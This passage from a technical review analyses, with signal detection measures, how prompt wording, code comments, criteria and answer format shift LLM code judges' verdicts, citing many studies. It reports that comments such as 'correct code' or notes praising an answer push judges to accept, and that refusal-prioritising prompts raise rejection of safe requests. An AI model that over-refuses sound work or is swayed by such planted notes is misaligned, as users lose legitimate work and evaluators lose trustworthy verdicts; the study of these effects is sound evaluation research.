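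The claim that d' held steady is a little weaker than it looks. Under the two most detailed accounts, the judges caught every one of roughly 285 flawed recommendations, so the detection part of d' came from the correction for extreme rates. With ten times as many flawed recommendations, all caught, d' would have been about 3.3 instead of 2.7. The rise in false rejections does not depend on that correction, and it varied a great deal between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less.

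Chen and colleagues calculate that going from no account to a detailed one is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true of code that controls a pacemaker, but probably not of a restaurant recommendation.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) ran a broader test of prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The prompts fell into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one said when to apply it, and the clearest also said what to do in doubtful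 cases.

The task was refusing unsafe requests, not judging code, so an unsafe request plays the part of the faulty program and a refusal plays the part of the rejection. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured the influence of each factor with partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the factor accounts for once the other factors' contributions are set aside:

| Factor | Effect on threshold, c | Effect on d' |
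|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity | .188 | .014 (not significant) |
| Which model it was | .942 | .914 |

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusing than under those that prioritised answering. Clearer instructions lowered c, which measures response bias, from 0.51 to 0.36, but barely changed d', which measures the ability to discriminate, from 2.36 to 2.41. This suggests that a clearer prompt may not produce better judgement.

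The prompt family also had some effect on d'. Average d' was 2.46 under the "answer" prompts and 2.25 under the "evidence" prompts, a difference of 0.21. The difference in average c between the "answer" and "refuse" prompts was not much larger, at 0.25. The clearest contrast is that the threshold moved in the same direction in every model, while the direction of the differences in d' varied.

The ten open models each received 850 requests, but the three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received only 28 to 30 because of the cost. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the prompt family still affected the threshold (.215) more than d' (.060). Only eight of those requests were unsafe, so the d' values for individual frontier models are uncertain. The labels also contain some error, because the small Llama model that classified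 the responses agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105. It did better on refusals, matching 18 of the human's 21.

Prompts for judging code may not work the same way. Deciding whether a request is dangerous may depend more on policy than deciding whether a function adds two numbers, which would leave more room for the threshold to move. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that more elaborate prompts led to more rejections of correct code, so a lower threshold for rejecting code is a serious possibility too.

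### When the separation breaks down

In human experiments, changing the rewards for right and wrong answers is supposed to move the threshold without changing discriminability. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature does the same to language models. Three small models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The study used the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer as the evidence, and measured how well this separated right answers from wrong ones.

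Cacioli had predicted that only the threshold, c, would change, but AUROC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest temperature and the highest. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, because their accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature changes the answers a model writes, so the set of answers being sorted into right and wrong changed too.

A judge that gives a one-token verdict avoids that problem, because the program it judges stays the same at any temperature. But sampling adds some randomness to each verdict, so raising the temperature lowers the d' calculated from verdicts, even if the underlying probabilities still rank the programs in the same order.

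Cacioli also tried system prompts that told the models to be more or less cautious, which is closer to a change of judging criteria. The prompts didn't produce the expected graded shifts in threshold. The cautious prompt moved c by at most 0.11 and reduced discriminability by 0.11 to 0.25. So an instruction that seems to ask only for a different threshold can also make a model discriminate worse. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

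The simple formulas for d' and c rest on several assumptions, and for code judges each of them is open to doubt.

The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among faulty programs as among correct ones. That may well be false, since a deleted line can be obvious while a changed constant is almost invisible. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that verdicts alone can't test the assumption. Testing it requires graded answers, such as ratings from 1 to 6, because each cut-off on the scale acts as a separate threshold and gives another point on the ROC curve. Plotting z(detection rate) against z(false rejection rate) for these points should give a straight line with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. The slope should be lower if faulty programs vary more. In Cacioli's experiment, where right answers were the signal, the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. In studies of human memory,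 it is typically about 0.8.

A slope of 0.8 would change the calculation for GPT-3.5 considerably. Starting from the same 5%, a pure change of threshold would raise false rejections to 58% instead of 44%. The ordinary formula would then show d' falling from 1.2 to 0.8, as if the example had made the judge worse. If s is the slope, a measure called d_a corrects for this:

```
d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) - s × z(false rejection rate)]
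```

The formula in Cacioli's paper multiplies the detection term by s instead, but with s defined as this slope, its value would change as the threshold moves. When the curves aren't bell-shaped either, an AUROC calculated directly from graded scores is safer because it assumes no particular shape. For one of Cacioli's models, d_a changed substantially depending on how the scores were grouped, while AUROC was robust.

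The theory treats each verdict as a comparison between one graded quantity and one threshold. Dong and colleagues tested something similar by calculating how much each action in their questions would help or harm a situation. The models mostly responded to whether an action helped, accepting very helpful actions about as often as slightly helpful ones. If code judges are equally insensitive to degree, a prompt may not be able to trade detections against false rejections as smoothly as an ROC curve suggests.

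The measured threshold can also reflect a bias toward a particular answer. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing some questions, such as asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" now meant "act". In four of the 16 models tested, the apparent caution was mostly a bias toward the word "no". The other 12 remained cautious after the correction. Likewise, a code judge with a low c may need little evidence to report a fault, or it may just be biased toward the digit "2".

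Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, it changes with the difficulty of the faults. Suppose a judge always rejects 5% of correct programs. On obvious faults, with a d' of 3, its c is about 0.1, so it looks neutral. On subtle faults, with a d' of 1.2, its c is about 1.0, so it looks very reluctant to reject programs, although the judge has not changed. Values of c are therefore comparable between prompts only if the programs are the same, and comparing them across benchmarks is unsafe.

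Telling a better judge from a stricter one requires enough independent programs. With 100 correct programs and a true false rejection rate of 5%, d' has a margin of error of about ±0.4 from chance alone. Running the judge ten times on each program doesn't provide ten times the information, because the runs share whatever makes that program easy or hard. Chen and colleagues ran each condition three times and calculated uncertainty by treating the 19 tasks, not the 4,551 judgements, as independent.

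Verdicts alone, without graded scores, support some conclusions without any assumption about how detection trades off against false rejections. A prompt that raises detection without raising false rejections has produced better verdicts on those programs, apart from sampling error. When both rates rise, the one-shot judge can be compared with a baseline that keeps the zero-shot rejections and rejects some of the remaining programs at random. To raise detection from 33% to 85%, this baseline would have to reject about 78% of the programs the zero-shot judge accepted. If false rejections started at 5%, they would rise to 79%. A one-shot judge that reaches 85% detection with fewer false rejections than that does better than random extra strictness, though it may be no more discerning than the zero-shot judge would have been with a lower threshold for rejection.

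## How do the task wording, the layout of the input and the stated criteria change verdicts?

Some edits to a judging prompt, such as paraphrasing the instructions or replacing the label "Code:" with a row of dashes, don't change what counts as a correct program. If the verdict changes after such an edit, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. But if an edit changes the criteria, both verdicts may be right, as when a judge accepts a slow program and then rejects it once the prompt requires speed.

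Take a description that asks for the numbers in a list in ascending order, and this function:

```
def sort_list(items):
    result = [items[0]]
    for x in items[1:]:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] < x:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

The code works on ordinary lists but crashes on an empty one, because `items[0]` doesn't exist. It is also slow, taking about 500 billion comparisons on a list of a million different numbers already in order. Starting from `result = []` and looping over all of `items` fixes the crash but not the slowness. Python's built-in `sorted` has neither problem.

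| Program | Passes ordinary inputs | Handles every edge case | Is also efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function above | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Version without the crash | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Built-in `sorted` | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The labels used for scoring have to match the standard in the prompt. Suppose 100 sorting functions pass a suite of ordinary tests and are labelled correct, but 30 of them crash on an empty list. If the prompt changes to ask about every edge case and the labels stay the same, a flawless judge will reject those 30 and get a false rejection rate of 30%. Its d' and c would make it look worse or stricter, even though it answered the new question correctly.

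Many real edits are a mix of the two types. "Is this code correct?" can refer to any of the three standards in the table. A longer wording that specifies one standard clarifies the question, but it also changes it for a judge that was applying a different one.

### Task wording

*Bias in the Loop* tests prompt edits that should not change the verdict. The judge compares a good and a bad answer from CodeJudgeBench, labeled A and B, on tasks that involve writing code, repairing code or writing unit tests. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model of unspecified version.

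The standard prompt tells the judge to write its own solution first, compare both candidates with it and then choose. Eleven other versions each add one note about the candidates, such as that A is a refined revision and B is the unrefined draft, or that A follows an expert handbook. The notes don't alter the code, and the experimenters ran each pair in both orders, so a note applied to the bad answer as often as to the good one.

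These are results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code writing. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies:

| Note about A | Right when A is correct | Right when B is correct | Average accuracy | Share of choices for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 52.6% | 58% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93% | 8% | 50.5% | 92% |
| Refined revision | 87% | 17% | 51.9% | 85% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 24% | 51.0% | 77% |
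| Extended, highly detailed | 30% | 72% | 51.2% | 29% |

Depending on the note, the judge chose A between 29% and 92% of the time, while average accuracy stayed within about two points. Testing only pairs with the good answer first would have made it look as if a remark about tone raised the judge's accuracy from 61% to 93%.

This judge was hardly better than guessing to begin with, so it had little ability to lose. The note about tone reduced its accuracy on code repair from 58% to 53%. A stronger lean towards A would produce most of that fall by itself, since accuracy would have dropped to about 54% even if the judge had kept the same separation between good and bad answers on the z scale.

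Qwen3-4B was a better judge, averaging 71% on code writing, and the notes affected it less. Calling A a refined revision raised its accuracy from 68% to 77% when A was correct and lowered it from 75% to 65% when B was correct, so the average again barely changed. These figures are less reliable because the model gave a usable answer to only about half of these comparisons, and the accuracies exclude the rest.

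Like Li and Shin's experiment, the GPT results lack the reverse order. To save money, the experimenters reported GPT's accuracy only with the correct answer in position A. On code writing, the "refined" note raised accuracy from 80% to 89%, and the note about a highly detailed response lowered it to 70%. Without the reverse order, the gain could reflect better judgement or a pull towards A, and the paper warns against treating such gains as plain improvements. The direction of the effect also depended on the task. Attributing A to "AlphaCode2", a well-known model, raised GPT's accuracy on code repair from 83% to 86% but lowered it on unit tests from 77% to 63%.

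Repeating the runs doesn't expose a bias toward one option. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B made the same choice twice on 59% of the code-writing pairs without a note and on 86% with the note about tone. But choosing at random, with a 92% chance of picking A each time, would give the same choice twice on about 85% of pairs, so the increase doesn't show that the note made the model a more reliable judge.

It is sometimes reasonable for a judge to use such a note. If someone had revised A for correctness, that would be some evidence in its favour, and the judge had no evidence that the experimenters attached the note regardless. A confident tone is a much weaker reason. In either case the judge also had the code, so one that could assess it well should have needed the note only for close calls. The results roughly fit this, since the shifts for Qwen3-4B and GPT were usually largest on the hard pairs.

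*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* compared four prompts for judging single programs, using the same Java and Python functions. The prompts differed mainly in answer format, specifically in how much reasoning they requested. The paper measured agreement between verdicts and test results with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4-turbo's kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 on Java and from 0.05 to 0.11 on Python. The paper calls the variation between prompts rather minor, which is fair for GPT-4-turbo, but CodeLlama 34B's kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 on Java.

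Kappa can also stay the same when verdicts change a lot. On a test with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, kappa equals the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. A judge that rejects 30% of faulty programs and 10% of correct ones has a kappa of 0.2, as does a judge that rejects 90% of faulty programs and 70% of correct ones. The comparison of kappas therefore shows that none of the four prompts made these models good judges, but it doesn't show that the models rejected programs equally often under each prompt.

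### Input layout and the surface of the code

The program is also part of the input, and its appearance can change without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took human-written solutions to beginners' programming contests, 200 correct and 200 faulty in each of five languages, and removed all the comments. They then made six kinds of change that don't affect the output, such as adding a comment, giving the variables random names or inserting a function that nothing calls. The judge models, run at temperature 0, reasoned step by step before giving a verdict on each program.

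The table gives GPT-4o's results on Python, with d' and c calculated from the published rates:

| Change to the program | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 15% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 51% | 8% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 55% | 13% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | 61% | 15% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
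| One unused function | 67% | 22% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | 71% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Comments describing a different task | 83% | 40% | 1.2 | -0.3 |

With 200 programs of each kind, d' is uncertain by almost ±0.3, so the differences in d' here are too small to mean much, but the threshold moved by a full unit. GPT-4o could tell good programs from bad about equally well in every row, but changing a few words in a comment shifted the share of working programs it rejected between 8% and 40%.

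Adding the comment "correct code" to programs made every judge more likely to accept them, especially the weaker judges. Without the comment, Llama 3.1 70B rejected 51% of correct Python programs and 84% of faulty ones. With it, the model rejected 17% of correct programs and 58% of faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because the comment happened to offset its tendency to reject too many programs. A benchmark that reported only balanced accuracy would show an improvement, even though the comment also made the model accept more faulty programs.

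Larger models were not reliably more robust. Comments describing the wrong task shifted GPT-4o's rates by about 21 points on average, against 16 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the two Llama models showed a similar gap. Perhaps the larger models use the content of comments more when judging code. Rejecting such code is somewhat defensible, since a human reviewer might well refuse a correct function whose comments describe something else. The misleading comments leave the correct verdict unchanged only if the prompt asks about behaviour alone.

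Some of the pressure towards acceptance seems to come from length. Moon and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Python programs with random variable names of 1 to 48 letters. One-letter names made it slightly more likely to reject programs, while longer names made it more likely to accept them, and this effect grew with length. Unused functions also made this judge more likely to accept programs. Adding eight of them made the programs about five or six times as long, raised acceptance of correct programs from 80% to 89%, and lowered detection of faulty ones from 64% to 47%, while d' stayed at about 1.2. Moon and colleagues suggest that models associate long names with sophistication, but acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of extra length from the effect of the added content.

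They also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging. Surface changes to comments and names then shifted its verdicts less, but it became worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones when the code was unmodified. It rejected 36% of correct programs instead of 20% and detected 70% of faulty ones instead of 64%, so its d' fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

Rewriting code statements without changing what they do also affects verdicts. The mutation experiment in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* included equivalent rewrites, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping two independent statements or renaming a variable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both rejected at least 88% of the mutants, but GPT-3.5 also rejected 46% of the equivalent rewrites in Java and 54% in Python, while GPT-4 rejected 21% in Java and 36% in Python.

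This is probably the closest available answer to the question left open by Li and Shin's figure of 85, although the prompt and the code are different. Scored on mutants alone, GPT-3.5 would have received at least 88 here, even though it rejected about half of the working programs. Some of those rejections may not be due to the rewriting. The functions were selected because both models had accepted them once, and some of those acceptances were surely luck. A second verdict on the unchanged functions would have shown how often verdicts change without any edit, but the models judged only the mutants and the rewrites.

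The relevant evidence on labels, delimiters and the order of the parts comes from tasks other than code. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several general question sets and tested 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters. It measured the logit, or raw score before conversion to a probability, that each model gave to a token of its answer. In all but two small GPT-2 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in this score than the question did.

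A template can account for much of the variation in a logit without changing the verdict, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If a new template raises the logits of "1" and "2" by three points each, the verdict stays the same. A template that makes a bare digit a more natural reply could easily do this. The result therefore doesn't show that the template affects the verdict more than the content does.

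Liu and Chu also offer an explanation of why equivalent prompts get different answers. Write h for the model's internal representation of the prompt and Δh for the difference between two versions of it. For small differences, the change in the log-probability of an answer is limited by a product:

```
|change in log-probability| ≤ |gradient| × |Δh|
```

The gradient measures how strongly the answer reacts to the representation. An ideal classifier would bring prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processed them, making Δh small, but in the language models Δh grew from layer to layer. Typing errors separated the representations more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases separated them least. A high limit on the change in the answer allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, and the approximation behind the limit is weakest when Δh is large. The analysis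 therefore makes it plausible that a typo in a judging prompt affects the verdict more than a synonym does, but testing this would require counting the verdicts that change on real code.

### Judging criteria

Published prompts define "correct" differently. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) uses a demanding prompt to select training data. The judge must consider whether the code solves the problem, handles all types of edge cases, covers every category of output, deals properly with invalid inputs and is sufficiently optimised in time and memory, then give a single 0 or 1 for correctness. The prompt doesn't specify whether one failed criterion is enough for a 0, so two judges could agree on every fact about a slow sorting function and still give it opposite scores.

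Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, treat many of the same faults as minor. Their system gives the model a list of common faults in four grades of severity, then converts the faults it finds into a score between 0 and 1. Applied to sorting functions, the standards compare like this:

| Fault | Every valid input, ignoring speed | Gureja and colleagues, if every criterion must hold | Tong and Zhang |
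|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts in the wrong order | Wrong | Wrong | Major |
| Crashes on an empty list | Wrong | Wrong | Small |
| Doesn't check for invalid input | Correct | Wrong | Negligible |
| Very slow on long lists | Correct | Wrong | Negligible |

Severity grades let whoever uses the score decide how severe an error must be for the code to fail, while a yes/no prompt leaves that decision to the model. But the grades may not match the labels from a test suite. For example, Tong and Zhang class a missing import statement as negligible, but a program without one will crash on its first test unless the test environment supplies it.

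In CodeJudge's own yes/no mode, the model writes an analysis of whether the code does what the task requires, then condenses that into a verdict without using the severity list. One example is a function that should sort the letters in each word but doesn't join them back together. It gets 0.5 on the severity scale, for one major fault, and a "no" in the yes/no mode.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* gives some idea of whether stating the criteria better would remove many wrong verdicts. It examined a sample of misjudgements from each of eight models, up to 15 of each kind, and recorded the reasons for them. The prompts asked only whether the code correctly implemented the description.

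In 33% of the false rejections, the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported a requirement as missing when the code met it. In another 19%, it misread the code. An instruction such as "ignore speed" would do nothing for either kind of error. It might help with a less common group, in which the judge rejected working code for being inefficient or for another reason unrelated to correctness. In a few cases, the judge was right and the tests had missed a fault.

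The false acceptances had a different mix of causes:

- In 37%, the judge overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for null values that the description had explicitly requested.
- In 32%, it didn't know about other code in the project that a working solution needed to use.
- In 27%, the description was ambiguous.

Telling the judge to check edge cases might catch some of the overlooked behaviour. Fixing the other two causes requires more information about the task, and a stricter standard would probably make the judge guess "wrong" more often without giving it that information. The percentages pool eight models, several of which judged very poorly, so a current model's mistakes may be split quite differently among the causes.

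Even GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in that study, was more lenient on Java than on Python under the same criterion. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the faulty ones, but only 46% of the correct Python functions and 35% of the faulty ones. By the usual formulas, its threshold c was about 0.3 for Java and -0.2 for Python. The model had to judge whether the code met all the functional requirements in the description. That criterion evidently didn't specify how much doubt should count against a program.

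We can't tell from Gureja and colleagues' results how their extra criteria affected such errors. They had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose solutions with the demanding prompt, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the choices and measured how well it wrote code. It did about as well as a model trained on solutions that had passed a careful set of tests, and better than one trained on solutions that had passed only basic tests. This is useful for filtering data, but a judge can select good training material even if it rejects many correct programs, as long as enough good ones remain.

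The two judges had the same criteria, but their selections overlapped by only 49%. This figure may understate their agreement, because each judge picked only one solution per problem from several attempts. Two judges that accepted the same five solutions could still pick different ones.

Stricter criteria are also harder to check, because the labels have to cover the same edge cases as the prompt. In a study by Gureja and colleagues, programming experts reviewed tests that a model had written for 300 Python samples. They found 21% of the tests correct and complete, and about 54% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. With labels like these, even a judge that applied "every edge case" perfectly would be scored as making both false rejections and false acceptances.

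To measure the effect of one criterion, researchers would have to run the judge on the same programs with and without it and report errors on correct and faulty programs separately. For example, adding the efficiency clause to a prompt that already covers edge cases should change the verdict on the repaired sorting function from "correct" to "wrong" and leave the verdict on `return sorted(items)` unchanged. If the judge starts rejecting `sorted` as well, the clause has made it stricter about everything. This could well happen, since clearer instructions in Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusal experiment moved the threshold and barely changed d'.

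## How does the required form of the answer change verdicts?

A language model generates each token using only the prompt and the tokens it has already written. For example, a function meant to count the vowels in a word might start its loop at the second letter. A model judging the code could catch the fault by tracing the loop on "apple" and getting 1 instead of 2. If it writes out these steps, the wrong count is already in the text when it picks its verdict, but if its first token must be the verdict, it has to do all the tracing in the internal computation behind that token.

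| Answer format | What the verdict can draw on |
|---|---|
| One token | The prompt |
| Verdict, then reasons | The prompt |
| Reasons, then verdict | The prompt and the written reasons |
| Hidden reasoning, then a short answer | The prompt and the hidden reasoning |

Reasons written after a verdict can't have informed it, but asking for them can still change the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. Reasoning before the verdict doesn't always help. If the model invents a requirement while reasoning, its verdict will depend on that requirement too.

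### Asking for reasons after the verdict

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested this with five models on pairs of correct and buggy Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP (short exercises) and QuixBugs (a small set of algorithms with known bugs). The Direct prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". The Explain prompt asked for a verdict and then a short explanation. The Full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the answer was "no", an explanation and a corrected program.

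These are the HumanEval results. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with the log-linear correction applied throughout:

| Model and prompt | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Direct | 26.2% | 2.4% | 2.55 | -0.65 |
| GPT-4o, Explain | 58.5% | 0% | 2.53 | -1.48 |
| GPT-4o, Full | 73.2% | 0% | 2.13 | -1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Direct | 26.2% | 2.4% | 2.55 | -0.65 |
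| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Explain | 34.1% | 1.2% | 2.57 | -0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Full | 36.0% | 0.6% | 2.72 | -1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Direct | 25.6% | 8.5% | 2.00 | -0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Explain | 23.2% | 7.3% | 2.16 | -0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Full | 34.1% | 5.5% | 1.98 | -0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Direct | 57.3% | 17.1% | 0.76 | -0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Explain | 86.6% | 6.7% | 0.38 | -1.29 |
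| Llama 3.1 8B, Full | 84.1% | 6.1% | 0.53 | -1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, Direct | 35.9% | 6.7% | 1.83 | -0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, Explain | 31.1% | 14.6% | 1.53 | -0.28 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, Full | 48.8% | 4.9% | 1.66 | -0.80 |

With 164 programs of each kind, the d' values have a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 to ±0.5.

GPT-4o rejected 96 working programs when the prompt asked for an explanation, compared with 43 when it didn't, but it also caught four more faulty ones. The Full prompt, which also asked for a fix, led it to reject another 24 working programs and caught no more faulty ones, since the explanation prompt had already caught them all. On a test made up only of faulty programs, like Li and Shin's, the Full prompt would have scored 100%.

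By these figures, asking for an explanation mainly moved GPT-4o's threshold. However, the d' values of 2.55 and 2.53 are weaker evidence that d' stayed the same than they appear. GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs under either longer prompt, so the part of d' that reflects detecting faults depends entirely on the correction. Zero acceptances out of 164 is compatible with an underlying false acceptance rate of up to about 1.8%. At that rate, d' would be about 1.9 under Explain and 1.5 under Full, while at 0.1% it would be about 2.9 and 2.5. GPT-4o may therefore have become somewhat worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, or slightly better. The fall in c is more certain, since even at 1.8% c would reach about -1.2 under Explain.

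On MBPP, for example, GPT-4o's false rejections rose from 184 to 380 and then to 451, out of about 513, and its false acceptances fell from 19 to none under Explain. By the same calculation, d' rises from 2.1 to 2.5 while c falls from -0.7 to -1.9. Part of this rise in d' is an artefact, because the correction for zero misses gives a higher value in a larger sample.

Claude also became stricter, but much less so than GPT-4o. Llama became stricter and probably worse at judging code. Under Explain, it rejected 87% of the correct programs and 93% of the faulty ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. Mistral became more lenient under Explain, accepting more of both the correct and the faulty programs on HumanEval and MBPP.

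Gemini's apparent shift under the Full prompt may be noise. When the study reran that prompt as the baseline for a later experiment, Gemini's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 34% to 25%, about the same as its Direct rate. Claude's rose from 36% to 46% between the two runs. GPT-4o's went from 73% to 71%, and its shift of about 45 points under the Full prompt is much larger than any of these differences between runs.

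The Full prompt asks for a verdict of only "YES" or "NO" in its first step, an explanation in the second, and a fix in the third. If the models followed these instructions, they gave their verdicts before explaining anything. The experiment thus provides little evidence about reasoning before a verdict, although the paper presents its result as a challenge to the common belief that explanatory steps improve a model's reasoning. The result does show that announcing further work can change the verdict that comes before it.

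One plausible cause is that both extra steps in the Full prompt apply only to faulty code, which may suggest that defects are expected. According to the paper, its prompts may indeed have signalled different standards of review. A prompt that asked for an explanation only after a "yes" would test this idea, but the study did not include one.

#### The reasons the models gave

The study sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. In 48%, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong or missing a step, often without giving an input that would prove it. Another 14% added a requirement that the description didn't contain, 13% claimed an error at a boundary, such as `<` where `<=` belonged, and 12% misread the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare, so an instruction to ignore them would have prevented few false rejections.

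The models wrote these explanations after their verdicts, so the explanations may be justifications rather than causes. When GPT-4o checked its own answers, it found 61 in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 93% of these, it had rejected code that the explanation described as fine. Gemini had 147 contradictory answers, and in 88% of them it had accepted the code and then described a defect. If these models had written the same explanations first, many of those verdicts would presumably have been the opposite.

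GPT-4o sometimes rejected faulty programs for the wrong reason. When it correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation matched the recorded symptom 98% of the time but the recorded type of bug only 59% of the time. The symptom is easy to match because its label may be as broad as "incorrect output". A detection rate counts a correct rejection as a full success even if the model blamed a line that works.

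The paper's remedy is to run the code when a judge rejects a program and supplies a fix. A filter tests both versions and overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix does no better. This cut GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 71% to 23%, while false acceptances rose from 0 to 1.8%. The filter could be very useful in practice, but its tests include the benchmark's own, which the reference solutions pass by design, so the correct verdicts are partly built into the tests. The filter also corrects verdicts without improving the model's ability to read code.

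### Reasoning before the verdict

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, reported an earlier version of the same study that used only correct programs. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval again rose with each added request, from 48% to 78% to 89%. The later study found the same trend, but the earlier rates are 16 to 21 percentage points higher for nominally the same model and benchmark, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single false rejection rate.

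Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that asked for analysis before the verdict and did not ask for a fix. In the first, the model listed the obligations in the description and checked the code against each. In the second, it summarised what the program should do and what the code did, then compared the two. GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval fell to 28% with the first prompt and 15% with the second, but on MBPP the first prompt raised them from 36% to 52%. Jin and Chen credit the prompts with directing the model's attention to functional differences. The test included no faulty programs, so the gains could equally come from the model becoming more lenient.

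In *HoarePrompt*, Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 645 solutions to recent problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Of these, 322 were faulty. Many of the faulty ones were a contestant's last failed attempt before a correct one, so the bugs are subtle. A plain prompt asked the model to answer "True" or "False", and a step-by-step prompt asked it to explain its reasoning before giving the same kind of answer.

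| Model and prompt | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 81% | 85% | 0.2 | -0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | 44% | 52% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain | 77% | 87% | 0.4 | -0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, step by step | 56% | 68% | 0.3 | -0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, plain | 62% | 77% | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 29% | 47% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
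| Llama 3.1 70B, plain | 33% | 49% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 27% | 42% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

(The published step-by-step row for Llama contradicts itself, with 73% of correct programs accepted and 33% rejected. Its balanced accuracy implies that it rejected about 42% of the faulty programs, not the 49% that the printed rate would give, and the table uses that figure.)

None of these models could do the task well, and reasoning before answering barely changed that. But it made all four more likely to accept code, and the Qwen models much more likely. On a test containing only faulty programs, Qwen2.5-72B's score would have dropped from 77 to 47, and someone might have concluded that reasoning step by step had damaged its understanding of code.

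Even with the plain prompt, the Qwen models explained their verdicts, averaging at least 400 tokens per answer, while Llama wrote little more than the verdict. Since the answer template contains only a verdict, the Qwen models may well have given it first and explained it afterwards. If so, their rows compare answers that give reasons after the verdict with answers that give them before it, and only Llama's rows compare answers with and without reasons.

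Reasoning makes a judge more lenient, perhaps because a model's explanation of a plausible program tends to sound like the description. Bouras and colleagues saw something similar when they audited their own method's errors. When the code resembled the description, the model sometimes relied on the description and ignored notes in the program that contradicted it.

Those notes did improve discrimination. The paper's method, HoarePrompt, has the model work through the program piece by piece and describe the possible values of the variables after each branch and loop. It then inserts the descriptions as comments and asks for a verdict. With these comments, d' rose to between 0.4 and 0.75, and every model scored higher than with either simple prompt. HoarePrompt used about 64 times as many tokens as the step-by-step prompt, and Llama still accepted 69% of the faulty programs. Making the model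 work out specific facts about the code seems to help much more than a general request to think first.

The order of reasons and verdict does not affect a judge's strictness consistently. Mistral is an exception to the pattern that giving reasons after the verdict makes a judge strict. Gemini is an exception to the pattern that giving them first makes a judge lenient, since it rejected more correct programs when Moon and colleagues had it write test cases before its verdict. The studies also differ in their models, programs and prompt wording.

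*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) swapped only the order of the verdict and justification, but it tested fact-checking rather than code. When the justification came first, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3-8B. The study also included LLaDA, a diffusion model, which fills in its text over several passes rather than from left to right. LLaDA settled its verdict in the first few passes even when the prompt asked for the justification first, so for such a model the order in the text is weak evidence of which was produced first.

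#### Hidden reasoning

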